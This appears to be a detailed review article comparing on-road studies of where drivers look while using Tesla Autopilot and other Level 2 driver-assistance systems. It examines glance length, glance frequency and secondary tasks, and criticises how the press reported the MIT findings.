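When checked, the MIT model reproduced the observed pattern of glances across drivers. It must do this to be useful in crash simulations, but the test isn't very severe. Reproducing the glances used to build a model is easier than predicting those of new drivers, or of the same drivers in heavy rain. Anyone using the model to simulate a whole trip would also be relying on glances from the half-minute around the moment Autopilot was switched off.

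### Longer glances, or more of them?

The model lets the researchers separate the length of glances from their frequency. Every kind of off-road glance tended to be longer with Autopilot on. Glances to mirrors and side windows, the ones most useful for driving, became less frequent. Glances down and to the centre stack were the most frequent and the longest. The length of glances at the road hardly changed.

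The clearest difference is in long glances. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or to the centre stack lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, report the same result as a 425% increase and add that mean glance duration rose by 0.3 seconds. The percentages are consistent, since a 425% increase from about 4.2% gives 22%.

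Ebel and colleagues report that the mean glance was 0.3 seconds longer with driver assistance than in manual driving, while the share of glances over two seconds rose about fivefold, from 4% to 22%. If both figures describe the same glances, as they appear to, the typical look at the screen may have changed very little while a minority of looks became much longer. For example, if 18 glances in every hundred stretched from one second to 2.5 and the rest stayed as they were, the mean would rise by 0.27 seconds, almost exactly the reported amount. If every glance had instead lasted 0.3 seconds longer, 18% of the glances in manual driving must have lasted between 1.7 and 2 seconds, which would be odd when only 4% lasted longer than that. Reporting only the mean would have made the change seem trivial.

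I would put less weight on the exact ratio. The study includes only 48 minutes of manual driving. If drivers looked down two or three times a minute, 4% of those glances is about five, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. Drivers are also unusually attentive just after taking hold of the wheel, because they are busy. Ulitskaya (2021), in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, says that the researchers also compared their 22% with two earlier studies of other cars with driver assistance, which found 8 to 11%. The Autopilot figure is about two to three times as high, which is still a large difference, though the studies differed in cars, drivers and coding.

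The conference paper found that drivers looked away from the road more often with Autopilot on, and CNN, in a passage that MIT News quotes, reported that drivers "glanced more frequently away from the road". Glances away can become more frequent and also take up a larger share of the time only if looks at the road get shorter. If looks at the road stayed the same length, a rise in the eyes-off-road share from 24% to 36%, the 2020 paper's figures, would require the average glance away to last 78% longer. Drivers would then look away about 16% less often, because each cycle of looking at the road and away would take longer.

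The findings are consistent if drivers often made more than one coded glance before looking back at the road, for example from the lap to the screen. A change in what they looked at must also partly explain why they looked away for longer on average. A glance at a mirror is shorter than a look at a phone, so replacing mirror glances with phone glances lengthens the average time away even if neither kind gets longer. Drivers on Autopilot probably looked away from the road about as often as before, rather than more often, but for longer each time, and they learned less about the traffic around them.

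The owners' on-road glances stayed the same length, and the researchers concluded that longer glances ahead had not compensated for the extra time off the road. A driver freed from steering has every opportunity to compensate in this way, for example by following a three-second glance away with a long, careful look ahead. The result may disappoint anyone who expected relief from steering to improve supervision.

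### What the researchers claimed, and what the press made of it

Morando and colleagues concluded that the changes in glances suggested less visual attention to the road ahead with Autopilot on, and that this might call for better systems to manage drivers' attention. Smith quotes them as finding "evidence that drivers may not be using AP as recommended". They proposed that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, a mistake that good performance reinforces, or may simply be bored. Neither explanation follows from the video, which does not record what drivers believed.

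The MIT researchers did not say that the changed behaviour was dangerous. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) quotes them as saying it is "unknown what is a sufficient level of attention with automation" to match the safety of a conventional car. They added that looking off the road doesn't necessarily mean a driver is distracted, because the meaning of a glance depends on the driving situation. A three-second glance on an empty straight highway would look the same in the face video as one in merging traffic.

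The news coverage in September 2021 often dropped these limits. Fabiani (2021), in *New MIT study confirms Tesla's autopilot is indeed unsafe*, announced a conclusion that the researchers had declined to draw, and treated Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as one system. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* wrote of owners with "blind faith" in the technology. Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road* described the 290 switch-offs as moments when drivers "needed to take over". This wording implies slow reactions to emergencies, but the researchers studied drivers who changed modes in their own time.

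Business Insider, Smith and Ulitskaya all misreported 290 switch-offs of Autopilot as 290 people. MIT's whole programme, which covered every make of car, had only 122 drivers in its first 37 months. The error matters because how far the result applies to other Tesla owners depends mainly on the number of people studied, and many switch-offs by one driver add much less than the same number by different drivers. The glance data come from less than two and a half hours of video, or roughly 150 miles at highway speed, but several outlets quoted the programme's total of about 500,000 miles as the size of the study.

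Tesla's defenders also overstated the findings. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, was right that the study contained no evidence of more crashes, but described the 500,000 miles as Autopilot driving, when the total included manual driving. CleanTechnica concluded that Autopilot makes owners feel safe enough to look away for longer. Owners may well have felt safe, but the study didn't measure how they felt. ScienceAlert was more careful than most. It reported the 290 events correctly, gave both the 22% and the 4%, and told readers that the study made no link between attention and safety.

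According to MIT News, TechCrunch described the study's goal as advocating systems that manage driver attention, but the journal paper's stated objective was to present a model that could simulate glances. The recommendation about managing attention followed from the results. It clearly applied to the Teslas in the study, which did not take into account where the driver was looking.

### The earlier MIT finding that drivers stayed vigilant

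Two years before the headlines about inattention, a study from the same MIT programme, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) by Lex Fridman and colleagues, found that drivers maintained what the researchers called functional vigilance. The drivers covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. Annotators reviewed 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", meaning difficult moments that could in principle have led to a crash. Several people then judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that the driver had done so in every case.

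Functional vigilance is a measure of outcomes. The definition quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* covers a driver's ability "to detect critical signals" and to judge when and where to hand over to the automation and when to take back control. A driver who read messages for ten minutes on an empty road could still be functionally vigilant if they looked up and took over before reaching roadworks, but a glance study would count those ten minutes as bad supervision.

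The two MIT results could both be true of the same owners, despite their apparent contradiction. Drivers may look away more with Autopilot on but choose quiet moments to do so, as Loveday suggests experienced users do. Morando and colleagues also allow for this when they caution against judging glances apart from the driving situation.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Fridman and colleagues started from 8,729 disengagements, which would not include a case where the driver never noticed a hazard and the car happened to get past it. The people judging the responses also knew how each situation had ended. The Drive points out that the data contained no crashes. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, gives a total of 323,384 miles for the project, which puts the Autopilot share at about 112,500 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need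 more than nine years to cover that distance, and many people go that long without a crash.

The Drive also objected that MIT recruited owners through flyers, social networks and Tesla forums, where enthusiasm for the company is high and many members own its shares. Such owners may drive carefully for a study that could make Autopilot look good. The writer, Edward Niedermeyer, admits to a poor opinion of Fridman, who had blocked him on Twitter, but the objection doesn't depend on that opinion. It also applies to Morando and colleagues, who used Tesla drivers from the same programme, though there it suggests that the measured share of time spent looking away may be too low. If enthusiasts who were being careful looked away 36% of the time, less careful owners may look away more.

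Fridman and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They warned that Tesla owners are unusually keen on technology, that the study had no teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. They also thought Autopilot's imperfections might have kept drivers alert, because owners who had seen it fail knew roughly where it would fail again. If that is right, drivers could become less vigilant as the system improves. The Drive says Musk left out the researchers' caveats when he quoted the paper in support of Autopilot.

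Rei breaks down drivers' responses to 8,682 tricky situations, slightly fewer than the 8,729 in the abstract. In 90.6% of them, the driver anticipated the problem and acted before it developed. In 4.5%, the driver responded promptly to something already under way, and the remaining 4.9% were labeled "other".

A driver who often looks away can still anticipate roadworks, junctions and heavy traffic, because they are visible well in advance and a look up every few seconds is enough to catch them. A long glance at the screen is dangerous when something happens without warning, like a car braking hard or a truck crossing the lane. Only about 390 of the study's nearly nine thousand cases (4.5%) were of that kind. Drivers handled all of them in time, which is good evidence that they don't often fail. But drivers who failed once in every 130 such events would still have a 5% chance of getting through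 390 without a failure.

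## Do drivers in other on-road studies look away for longer with the system on?

Drivers in other on-road studies mostly do look away for longer with the system on. The MIT glance data describe Tesla owners in the half-minute around a switch-off, but other researchers have recorded drivers during ordinary use, including commuters in a Tesla Model S, owners around Washington, D.C., Volvo drivers in western Sweden and Mercedes employees in test cars. Drivers spent a larger share of their time looking away with the assistance on in every one of these studies that compared it. Results for average glance length range from no measurable change to a clear increase, and the longest glances tend to change most.

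### Borrowers and owners on the commute

In a study funded by a Toyota safety research centre, Gaspar and Carney of the University of Iowa had ten people drive a Tesla Model S for a week on their daily commute along a busy stretch of interstate. They told the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable, and coded their glances by hand from video of their faces. With Autopilot on, drivers made longer single glances off the road, and the longest total time they spent looking away in a cluster of glances also rose. Gaspar and Carney suspect that Autopilot makes people more willing to take an occasional very long look away, which they call an "outlier" glance.

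The drivers looked at the road ahead 74% of the time and at the instrument panel 13% of the time, so the panel accounted for half of their time looking away from the road. They were probably supervising the system during many of those panel glances, and counting the panel as road would lower these commuters' eyes-off-road share from 26% to 13%.

Telling people to use Autopilot makes the comparison fairer because they have less chance to save it for the easiest stretches. It also means they drive more with Autopilot and less without it, which tends to make the longest glance on Autopilot longer even if their behavior doesn't change. A week of driving by ten people can show that outlier glances happen on a real commute, but it can't reliably show how common they are among owners.

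Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, compared driving with the assistance active to driving with it available but inactive. They used data from 19 of the 50 drivers whom the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) had recorded in their own vehicles, mostly commuting around Washington. With the assistance active, drivers spent more time looking away from the road, glanced away more often and for longer, and were more likely to be browsing on a phone. Noble (2020), in *Behavioral Adaptation to Driving Automation Systems*, adds that owners in this group tended to switch the systems on more often in suitable road environments.

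Ebel and colleagues, summarising the same study, report that the average length of off-road glances did not change significantly. As with the MIT owners, a few very long looks may account for most of the change. The sample was also small (n = 148), so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in the average.

### Ordinary streets and junctions

Most glance studies concern highways, where nobody crosses the road and other cars join at ramps. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, studied streets with driveways, car-park exits and junctions. Two of the researchers work at VTTI and the third at General Motors. They used the 12 Tesla owners among the same 50 drivers, aged 32 to 68, and coded 771 epochs of 30 seconds each, in which the car approached a junction at 20 to 55 mph. Steering and speed were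 both automated in 439 epochs, and neither was in the other 332.

They ran every analysis under two definitions of looking away. The forward-only definition counts any glance away from the road ahead as off-road, including glances at mirrors. The driving-related definition counts glances at mirrors, windows and the instrument panel as on-road. It still counts glances at the centre screen, phones, passengers and objects in the cabin as off-road, along with over-the-shoulder looks and closed eyes.

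| Average per 30-second epoch | Forward-only: on / off | Difference (95% interval) | Driving-related: on / off | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time off road | 6.88 s / 4.58 s | 2.3 s (1.4 to 3.2) | 3.94 s / 2.05 s | 1.9 s (1.1 to 2.7) |
| Mean glance | 0.90 s / 0.70 s | 0.20 s (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.88 s / 0.56 s | 0.32 s (0.21 to 0.43) |
| Longest glance | 1.79 s / 1.12 s | 0.67 s (0.45 to 0.89) | 1.39 s / 0.73 s | 0.66 s (0.44 to 0.88) |
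| Number of glances | 7.00 / 5.94 | 1.1 (0.2 to 1.9) | 3.35 / 2.35 | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) |

The intervals are calculated from the F statistics that Anderson and colleagues report for each comparison. All eight differences are in the same direction, and none of the intervals includes zero. Under the forward-only definition, drivers looked away for 23% of the 30 seconds with Autopilot on and 15% with it off. The shares were 13% and 7% under the driving-related definition.

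The commuters' glances at the panel raise the question of whether the extra looking away is just drivers checking on the system. Counting the panel as road shrinks the increase only from 2.3 to 1.9 seconds, so drivers spent most of the extra time looking at the screen, the phone, the passenger or something else in the cabin. However, any Model 3s among the Teslas would have had no separate panel, so some checks on the system may still count as off-road.

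The table also suggests that longer glances and more frequent glances contributed roughly equally to the increase in total glance time, a question the MIT data left open. Under the forward-only definition, dividing the total time by the number of glances gives an average of 0.98 seconds with Autopilot on and 0.77 with it off, an increase of about 27%, while the number of glances rose by 18%. Under the driving-related definition, the same calculation shows that glances were 35% longer and 43% more numerous.

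These averages are higher than the published means, especially under the driving-related definition, where they are 1.18 and 0.87 seconds against a published 0.88 and 0.56. The published means are probably lower because an epoch in which the driver never looked away counts as a mean glance of zero. If so, part of the published 57% rise in mean glance length comes from drivers who looked away at least once when they otherwise would not have.

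The intervals are probably too narrow. The statistical model allows for some drivers habitually looking away more than others, but it appears to treat Autopilot's effect on glances as the same for everyone. With only 12 drivers, two or three who responded strongly could account for much of the average effect. Anderson and colleagues call for a larger sample and for drivers outside a dense urban area.

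#### What changed at junctions

Under the forward-only definition, Autopilot drivers looked away for 2.9 seconds longer than manual drivers on stretches without a junction, and for 3.7 seconds longer when going straight through one. When turning, the difference was 0.3 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. The number of glances followed the same pattern. Manual drivers looked away less when they were about to cross a junction, but drivers on Autopilot did so only when they had to turn.

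This is a little worrying, because a car going straight through a junction still meets cross traffic, cyclists and people on foot. Anderson and colleagues suggest that crossing is less demanding than turning, and with the car handling speed and steering, drivers may feel they have nothing to do. But the researchers classified each epoch by its last six seconds. At the average speed of 43 mph, a car covers nearly 600 metres in 30 seconds, so most of the coded glances happened well before the junction. Autosteer also doesn't turn corners, so drivers in the turning epochs presumably did the turning themselves, and most had a hand on the wheel.

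The effect on ordinary streets looks weaker over a shorter window. The researchers compared the last ten seconds of each street epoch with 146 ten-second highway epochs from the same 12 owners. Under the driving-related definition, Autopilot added 0.95 seconds of looking away on highways (standard error 0.29) but only 0.30 seconds on streets (standard error 0.14), and the street increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Drivers seemed to keep some of their extra glances away for easier roads, as the ten seconds on streets included the junction, where looking away was riskiest.

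Some of the long glances happened when the car was barely moving. When Anderson and colleagues left out driving below 0.5 mph, the gap in the longest glance between driving with the system on and off fell from 0.67 to 0.45 seconds under the forward-only definition. About a third of the gap therefore came from cars in a queue or at a stop, where a long look at the screen is usually harmless. The remaining gap was still clear under both definitions. Drivers also took longer glances when the average speed was below 37 mph, whether the system was on or off. General Motors chose that threshold and kept its reasons private.

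With Autopilot on, the odds of driving hands-off were also higher, at three times those in manual driving (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). The coders counted a driver with only fingers or a wrist on the wheel as hands-off, which is why almost half of the manual epochs without a junction fall into that category. The ratio is therefore more informative than the hands-off share in either condition alone.

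### How much of the change comes from the steering?

A Level 2 system controls both speed and steering, so comparing it with manual driving can't show which of the two affects glances. Adaptive cruise control alone spares the driver from watching the gap to the car in front. Continuous steering should have a larger effect if drivers look back at the road because they need to stay in lane.

The Volvos that Morando and colleagues tracked in Sweden are a useful comparison because they fell just short of Level 2. Their lane keeping aid applied torque only near a lane marking and at speeds above 60 km/h. The driver steered the rest of the time.

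The drivers looked at the path ahead for a smaller share of the time with cruise control and the lane keeping aid on. The difference was statistically significant but small (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small), and even slight differences tend to be significant with more than ten thousand driving segments. About 4% of off-path glances lasted more than two seconds. That proportion did not differ significantly between assisted and manual driving (p = 0.06), and the effect size of 0.004 suggests that any difference was tiny.

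The comparison is also mostly between different people. The manual data come from eight drivers and the assisted data from 12, and only three drivers appear in both groups, so Morando and colleagues treated the groups as independent. A few habitually careful drivers in one group could create or hide a small difference.

On-path glances were longer with assistance on, and fewer of them lasted under a second, yet drivers spent a smaller share of the time looking at the path. Morando and colleagues explain that the share combines the length and frequency of glances. But their tracker recorded only two directions, so on-path and off-path glances must alternate, and the share depends only on their average lengths. Since off-path glances were about as long with assistance as without it, the longer on-path glances should have raised the share.

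A likelier explanation is that the researchers prepared the data differently for the two results. They calculated glance lengths only from glances that began and ended within a segment, and gave every driver equal weight. For the share of time, they included the cut-off glances and took medians over ten-second pieces, without the same weighting. A driver who stared ahead for a whole segment would count towards the share but contribute no complete glance. The small drop in on-path time may well be real, but the longer on-path glances are weak evidence that assisted drivers compensated for it.

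Drivers in both groups watched the road more closely when another car was within 50 metres, and the increase was larger in manual driving. That difference would be expected if the system relieves drivers of judging the gap, which they have to do by eye without cruise control. Drivers also looked ahead more in the dark, and with assistance on they did so whether or not they were following another car.

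#### A curve for glance lengths

Morando and colleagues also fitted a distribution to the glance lengths in each set, so that other researchers could simulate the behaviour. On-path glance lengths fitted an inverse normal distribution, which has a long tail to the right. Off-path glance lengths fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For manual driving, the logarithm of off-path glance length in seconds had a mean of −0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

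Those two numbers are enough to calculate how many glances should be long:

1. The median glance is *e* to the power −0.21, or 0.81 seconds.
2. The logarithm of two seconds is 0.69, which lies (0.69 + 0.21) / 0.50 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.
3. About 3.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, close to the 4% that the tracker recorded.

If every glance became 20% longer, the mean of the logarithms would rise from −0.21 to −0.03. Two seconds would then be only 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of long glances would double to about 7.5%. This could happen without any driver becoming reckless, because many glances that used to end just before two seconds would now end just after.

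The Volvo drivers didn't show such a shift, even when they were visibly busy with something else. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020) examined periods in which drivers looked back and forth between the road and elsewhere, and found a median off-path glance of 0.85 seconds with assistance and 0.83 without.

#### Touchscreens in Mercedes test cars

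Ebel and colleagues can separate the effect of cruise control from that of steering assistance because their drivers used the touchscreen in manual driving, with cruise control alone, and with cruise control and lane centring together. The last combination is Level 2 because lane centring steers continuously. More than 100 cars from Mercedes-Benz's own test fleet sent data over the air between October 2021 and January 2022, and a camera behind the steering wheel tracked where the driver was looking.

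Ebel and colleagues analyzed sequences of screen touches, each ending once the driver had not touched the screen for ten seconds. They dropped sequences with a belted passenger, who might have been the one touching the screen, and sequences in which the level of assistance changed. That left 8,655 sequences in manual driving, 770 with cruise control and 714 at Level 2.

Drivers' average glance at the screen was 12% longer with cruise control than in manual driving (95% interval about 7 to 16%, calculated from the standard error) and 20% longer at Level 2 (about 16 to 26%). In the model, a typical average was 1.25 seconds in manual driving and 1.5 seconds at Level 2. Ebel and colleagues also report a larger gap of 0.45 seconds. This is probably a difference between plain averages, which a few very long glances affect more than they affect a model of logarithms.

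Long glances changed much more. The odds that a sequence included a glance of more than two seconds were 2.7 times as high with cruise control as in manual driving (interval roughly 2.3 to 3.2), and 3.6 times as high at Level 2 (roughly 3.0 to 4.4). Odds ratios exaggerate the change in probability when an event is common, as it is here. For an average trip at each level, the model implies that the chance of a long glance about doubled, from 28% of sequences in manual driving to 51% with cruise control and 59% at Level 2.

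Ebel and colleagues compare their result, which they express as a 263% increase, with the 425% increase among the MIT owners. The 263% is the rise in the odds that a whole sequence contains a long glance, whereas the 425% is the rise in the proportion of individual glances that are long. A sequence with more glances has more chances to include a long one, so longer tasks could raise the first figure without changing the second.

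Most of the increase had already appeared with cruise control alone. On straight roads, the researchers found no significant difference between cruise control and Level 2 in the average glance or the chance of a long one. The automated steering did make a difference in curves, where the average glance above 100 km/h was 47% longer at Level 2 than with cruise control. This is plausible, because a car on a straight road roughly holds its line for a second or two unaided, while a fast curve requires steering. However, some of these conditions contain only 30 to 50 sequences, so the 47% could change a good deal with more data.

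So steering may matter less than expected on a straight motorway, where drivers use these systems most. Not having to watch the gap ahead seems to be enough to lengthen glances at a screen. In the Volvos, cruise control and occasional steering changed little, but the contrast is hard to interpret because the Volvo tracker grouped the screen with mirrors and everything else off the path.

Drivers also chose different tasks at Level 2. The odds that a sequence involved the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds for lists were 1.6 times as high. There was no such change for simple buttons. Maps and lists take more reading, and the glance models do not adjust for what was on the screen, so part of the 20% may come from harder tasks. This hardly matters for safety, since the driver is still looking down for longer. But a designer who wanted to shorten the glances might do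 more by simplifying the map than by changing the assistance.

Every sequence starts with a touch, so the data show where drivers look while using the screen but not how often they use it. The researchers also couldn't identify individual drivers, for privacy reasons. If the employees who liked Level 2 best were also the ones who took long looks at the screen, their habits would appear in the model as an effect of the system. All the drivers worked for Mercedes and held a special licence for prototypes, so they knew the cars better than most buyers do.

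### More tasks, or longer ones?

Drivers can spend more time looking away because they take on more secondary tasks, spend longer on each one, or look up less during it. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, addressed the first two possibilities with four naturalistic datasets. One covered drivers new to Level 2, two covered experienced users, and one covered cars without automation. Drivers took on secondary tasks more often with Level 2 active than with it available but inactive, and they spent a larger share of their time on them. The analysis of time share focused on phones.

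Anderson and colleagues found no clear difference in how often the 12 Tesla owners took on tasks. They counted 185 tasks in the 439 Autopilot epochs and 132 in the 332 others, or 42 and 40 per hundred epochs. The odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.55. That interval includes a considerable increase, so the results don't really conflict, and the larger dataset deserves more weight. The 12 owners do show that people can look away for longer without taking on many more tasks, and they may have done so by taking longer looks during the same tasks.

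In the 2026 study, drivers new to Level 2 took longer than experienced users over tasks involving the centre screen or instrument panel, the opposite of what you would expect if complacency grew with practice. But newcomers in such studies are often new to the car as well. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, an earlier analysis by Klauer, Han and colleagues, drew its inexperienced group from the field test by Russell and colleagues, who lent people cars different from their own. If the 2026 newcomers come from the same test, as seems likely, they may have taken longer because they were still looking for the right menu.

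Newcomers are slower at the screen but not more distracted overall. VTTI's summary of another analysis of two naturalistic studies reports that drivers with previous experience of the systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were active.

Task counts are only a rough guide to glances. A driver can talk hands-free for twenty minutes without looking away from the road, while choosing a song takes a few seconds, nearly all of them spent looking at the screen. A rise in secondary tasks supports the glance results most directly when the tasks require looking away, as with the phone browsing that Noble and colleagues saw.

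### Where the studies agree

The Virginia papers share drivers, so their matching results are not fully independent. Noble's 19 drivers, Anderson's 12 and the 33 experienced users in the earlier paper by Klauer and colleagues all come from the same 50 people around Washington. Klauer's paper adds 82 newcomers from a separate study, and they spent more time looking away with Level 2 active too. Both groups also drove faster with the system on, by an average of 4.6 mph for the newcomers and 2.7 mph for the experienced users, so the car travelled further during each second they looked away from the road.

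The most broadly supported finding is that drivers spend more time looking off the road with the system on. It appears among the MIT owners, in Virginia and, weakly, in Sweden. Long glances also last longer in the Iowa, Virginia and Mercedes data, which come from different drivers and recording methods. There is less evidence that drivers look away more often. Outside MIT, that evidence comes largely from VTTI's recordings, and the Mercedes and Volvo analyses don't test glance frequency. In the table, "on" and "off" refer to the assistance, and an empty cell means that the study contributes no comparison on that measure here.

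| Study | Average glance | Frequency | Share of time | Long glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney: Tesla, 10 commuters | | | | Longer single glances and clusters |
| Noble and colleagues: 19 owners | No significant change | More glances | Higher | Longer |
| Anderson and colleagues: 12 Tesla owners, forward-only | 0.90 s on, 0.70 s off | 14 per minute on, 12 off | 23% on, 15% off | Longest in 30 s: 1.8 s on, 1.1 s off |
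| The same 12 owners, driving-related | 0.88 s on, 0.56 s off | 6.7 per minute on, 4.7 off | 13% on, 7% off | Longest in 30 s: 1.4 s on, 0.7 s off |
| Morando and colleagues: Volvo, 17 drivers, below Level 2 | No clear change | | Slightly higher | No significant change, about 4% over 2 s |
| Ebel and colleagues: Mercedes, screen glances only | 20% longer | | | Odds of one in a sequence 3.6 times as high |
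| Klauer and colleagues (2026): four datasets, tasks only | | More tasks | More time in tasks | |

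## Why do some on-road studies find little or no change?

Russell and colleagues studied 120 drivers who borrowed cars, and found no clear change in how much they looked away when the car was both steering and controlling its speed. This large field test was the US road safety regulator's first study of how people use such systems in everyday driving. Only its result conflicts directly with the increases in looking away that other researchers found. Two smaller studies with reassuring results, of Tesla owners and of Utah commuters, do not, because the Tesla study did not really compare driving with and without Autopilot and the Utah study mostly did not measure glances.

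### What the 120 borrowers did

Coders noted whether the driver was doing anything besides driving in each random 15-second epoch. During secondary tasks, drivers had their eyes off the road 13.2% of the time with both features on, 11.2% with only one on and 11.7% with neither. The difference between having both features on and having neither on was about a fifth of a second per epoch. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11) after Russell and colleagues adjusted for traffic, weather, road type, age, gender and car.

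A p-value of 0.11 means that if the system had no effect on glances, about 11 of every 100 such studies would find differences at least this large by chance. It isn't the probability that the system has no effect. Nor does it show that drivers behave the same way in all three conditions, because a small but real increase would often produce a similar p-value. A confidence interval would show how large an increase is compatible with the data, but Russell and colleagues gave none for this comparison.

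Russell and colleagues' other main result came closer to the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. Drivers were doing a secondary task in about 60% of epochs with both features on and 66% with neither (p = 0.0506). The cut-off is only a convention, and 0.0506 is practically the same evidence as 0.0494. They therefore went too far in summarising the tasks as "not related to feature use", since their data lean towards slightly fewer tasks with the features on.

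Much of that decrease was in tasks that don't require looking away from the road. Talking and other mainly mental activities occurred in 39.0% of epochs with neither feature on and 31.7% with both on.

Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of how much drivers looked away overall. With both features on, drivers did other things in 60% of epochs and looked away for 13.2% of the time in those epochs, which is 7.9% of all the driving sampled. With neither on, the figures were 66% and 11.7%, which gives 7.7%. The totals are close because drivers with both features on did other things slightly less often but looked away slightly more while doing them.

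This leaves out epochs without a secondary task, in which long glances were rare. Even then, drivers looked at the instrument cluster for more than two seconds eight times with both features on, compared with once with neither. They were probably checking on the system.

Russell and colleagues also sent 48 other people on a four-hour highway trip, alone in a Tesla Model S. During secondary tasks, these drivers looked away 20.8% of the time with Autopilot on and 15.6% with neither feature on. That gap is more than three times as large as the one among the 120 borrowers, but its p-value is higher (0.25). The drivers kept Autopilot on for 88% of the miles, so the researchers had only 66 epochs of manual driving for comparison. An increase of a third could matter for safety, but this part of the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. Drivers again did secondary tasks less often with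 the system on, in 65% of epochs compared with 73% (p = 0.0512).

### Tesla owners and the car radio

*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) reports on 16 Tesla owners recorded for three consecutive days. The owners, 14 of them men, all used Autopilot daily, mostly on highways. Their off-road glances on Autopilot were "somewhat similar" to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, "though substantially more variable". Shutko worked on human factors at Ford, a competitor of Tesla.

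Drivers look away from the road to tune a radio, but most spend only a small part of a trip doing it. Owners who looked away like that throughout a drive on Autopilot would be looking away more than people usually do when driving manually. The greater variability also fits the occasional very long glances that Gaspar and Carney saw among Tesla commuters.

The figures for manual driving probably come from older research, because Shutko and colleagues set out to observe the owners with Autopilot engaged, and they cite T. H. Rockwell's 1988 work on drivers' spare visual capacity, a standard source on glances at car radios. If so, the study can't show whether any of the 16 owners changed their behaviour when they switched Autopilot on.

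### One day a week without automation

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that automation made drivers more distracted, and it had an unusually good control condition. Thirty people around Salt Lake City who had never used a Level 2 system commuted in a borrowed Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on interstates whenever they felt comfortable, and they used it more than 70% of the time.

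On one random day each week, the researchers told drivers to leave the automation off. This let the team compare automated driving with two kinds of manual driving: stretches on ordinary days when drivers chose to drive manually, and commutes on days when they had to. The team coded 297 hours of video. For the first viewing, they put painter's tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so that knowing this would not influence the coders.

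| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| All secondary tasks | More (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.31) |
| Texting | More (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.49) |
| Listening to the radio | More (p < 0.001) | More (p = 0.03) |
| Visible signs of fatigue | More (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.35) |

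The control days suggest that much of the increase in texting and tiredness seen with automation comes from when drivers choose to switch it on. Drivers used the automation less when traffic or weather was bad, and they may well have put their phones away at the same moments. If the researchers had only watched people drive as they pleased, they would have concluded that automation makes drivers text more and grow more tired.

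The control days also include both difficult and easy stretches, whereas drivers used the automation mostly on easy ones. This difference should make drivers look more distracted with the automation on, so the lack of a clear rise in texting is worth taking seriously.

However, Cooper and colleagues coded tasks, fatigue and fidgeting, not where drivers looked. A driver who texted for just as long but looked up less often would get the same score. The 12 Tesla owners whom Anderson and colleagues studied looked away for longer without clearly taking on more tasks, so the Utah result doesn't contradict the glance studies. With 30 drivers, the Utah study could also have missed a moderate increase in texting.

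In surveys, however, the same drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving with the automation on, as Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. In a separate test drive before the weeks of commuting, behavioural measures suggested that the drivers paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on. A researcher was in the car for that drive, so it is a poor guide to how people behave when commuting alone.

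### Do the epochs or the way of counting explain the conflict?

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, provide the best evidence on why the 120 borrowers differ from other drivers. They reanalysed the borrowers' data and compared it with data from 30 people driving their own cars. These owners belong to the same group of 50 drivers that the other Virginia studies drew on.

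Dunn and colleagues classified glances the same way for both groups. They counted glances at mirrors and the instrument panel as off-road, whereas Russell and colleagues counted glances at mirrors as on-road. They also separately measured glances unrelated to driving, much as Anderson and colleagues did. "Off" in the table means the system was available but inactive.

| Measure | Owners: on / off | Borrowers: on / off |
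|---|---|---|
| Time in all off-road glances | 20.3% / 13.0% | 16.8% / 18.1% |
| Time in glances unrelated to driving | 10.7% / 4.4% | 5.7% / 7.8% |
| Average longest glance in an epoch | 1.35 s / 0.94 s | 1.22 s / 1.40 s |
| Off-road glances over two seconds | 4.4% / 0.2% | 3.4% / 3.3% |
| Epochs with a secondary task | 58% / 47% | 60% / 69% |

Every difference among the owners was statistically significant. Among the borrowers, secondary tasks, time spent on glances unrelated to driving and the longest glance all decreased significantly, but the other two differences were not significant. The figures for the longest glance and for glances over two seconds exclude epochs in which the driver never looked away.

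The owners made roughly 18 long glances with the system on, judging from the number of epochs and glances. The 0.2% with it off probably represents a single glance. The difference is clear, but the large ratio between the two percentages means very little when one of them probably rests on a single glance.

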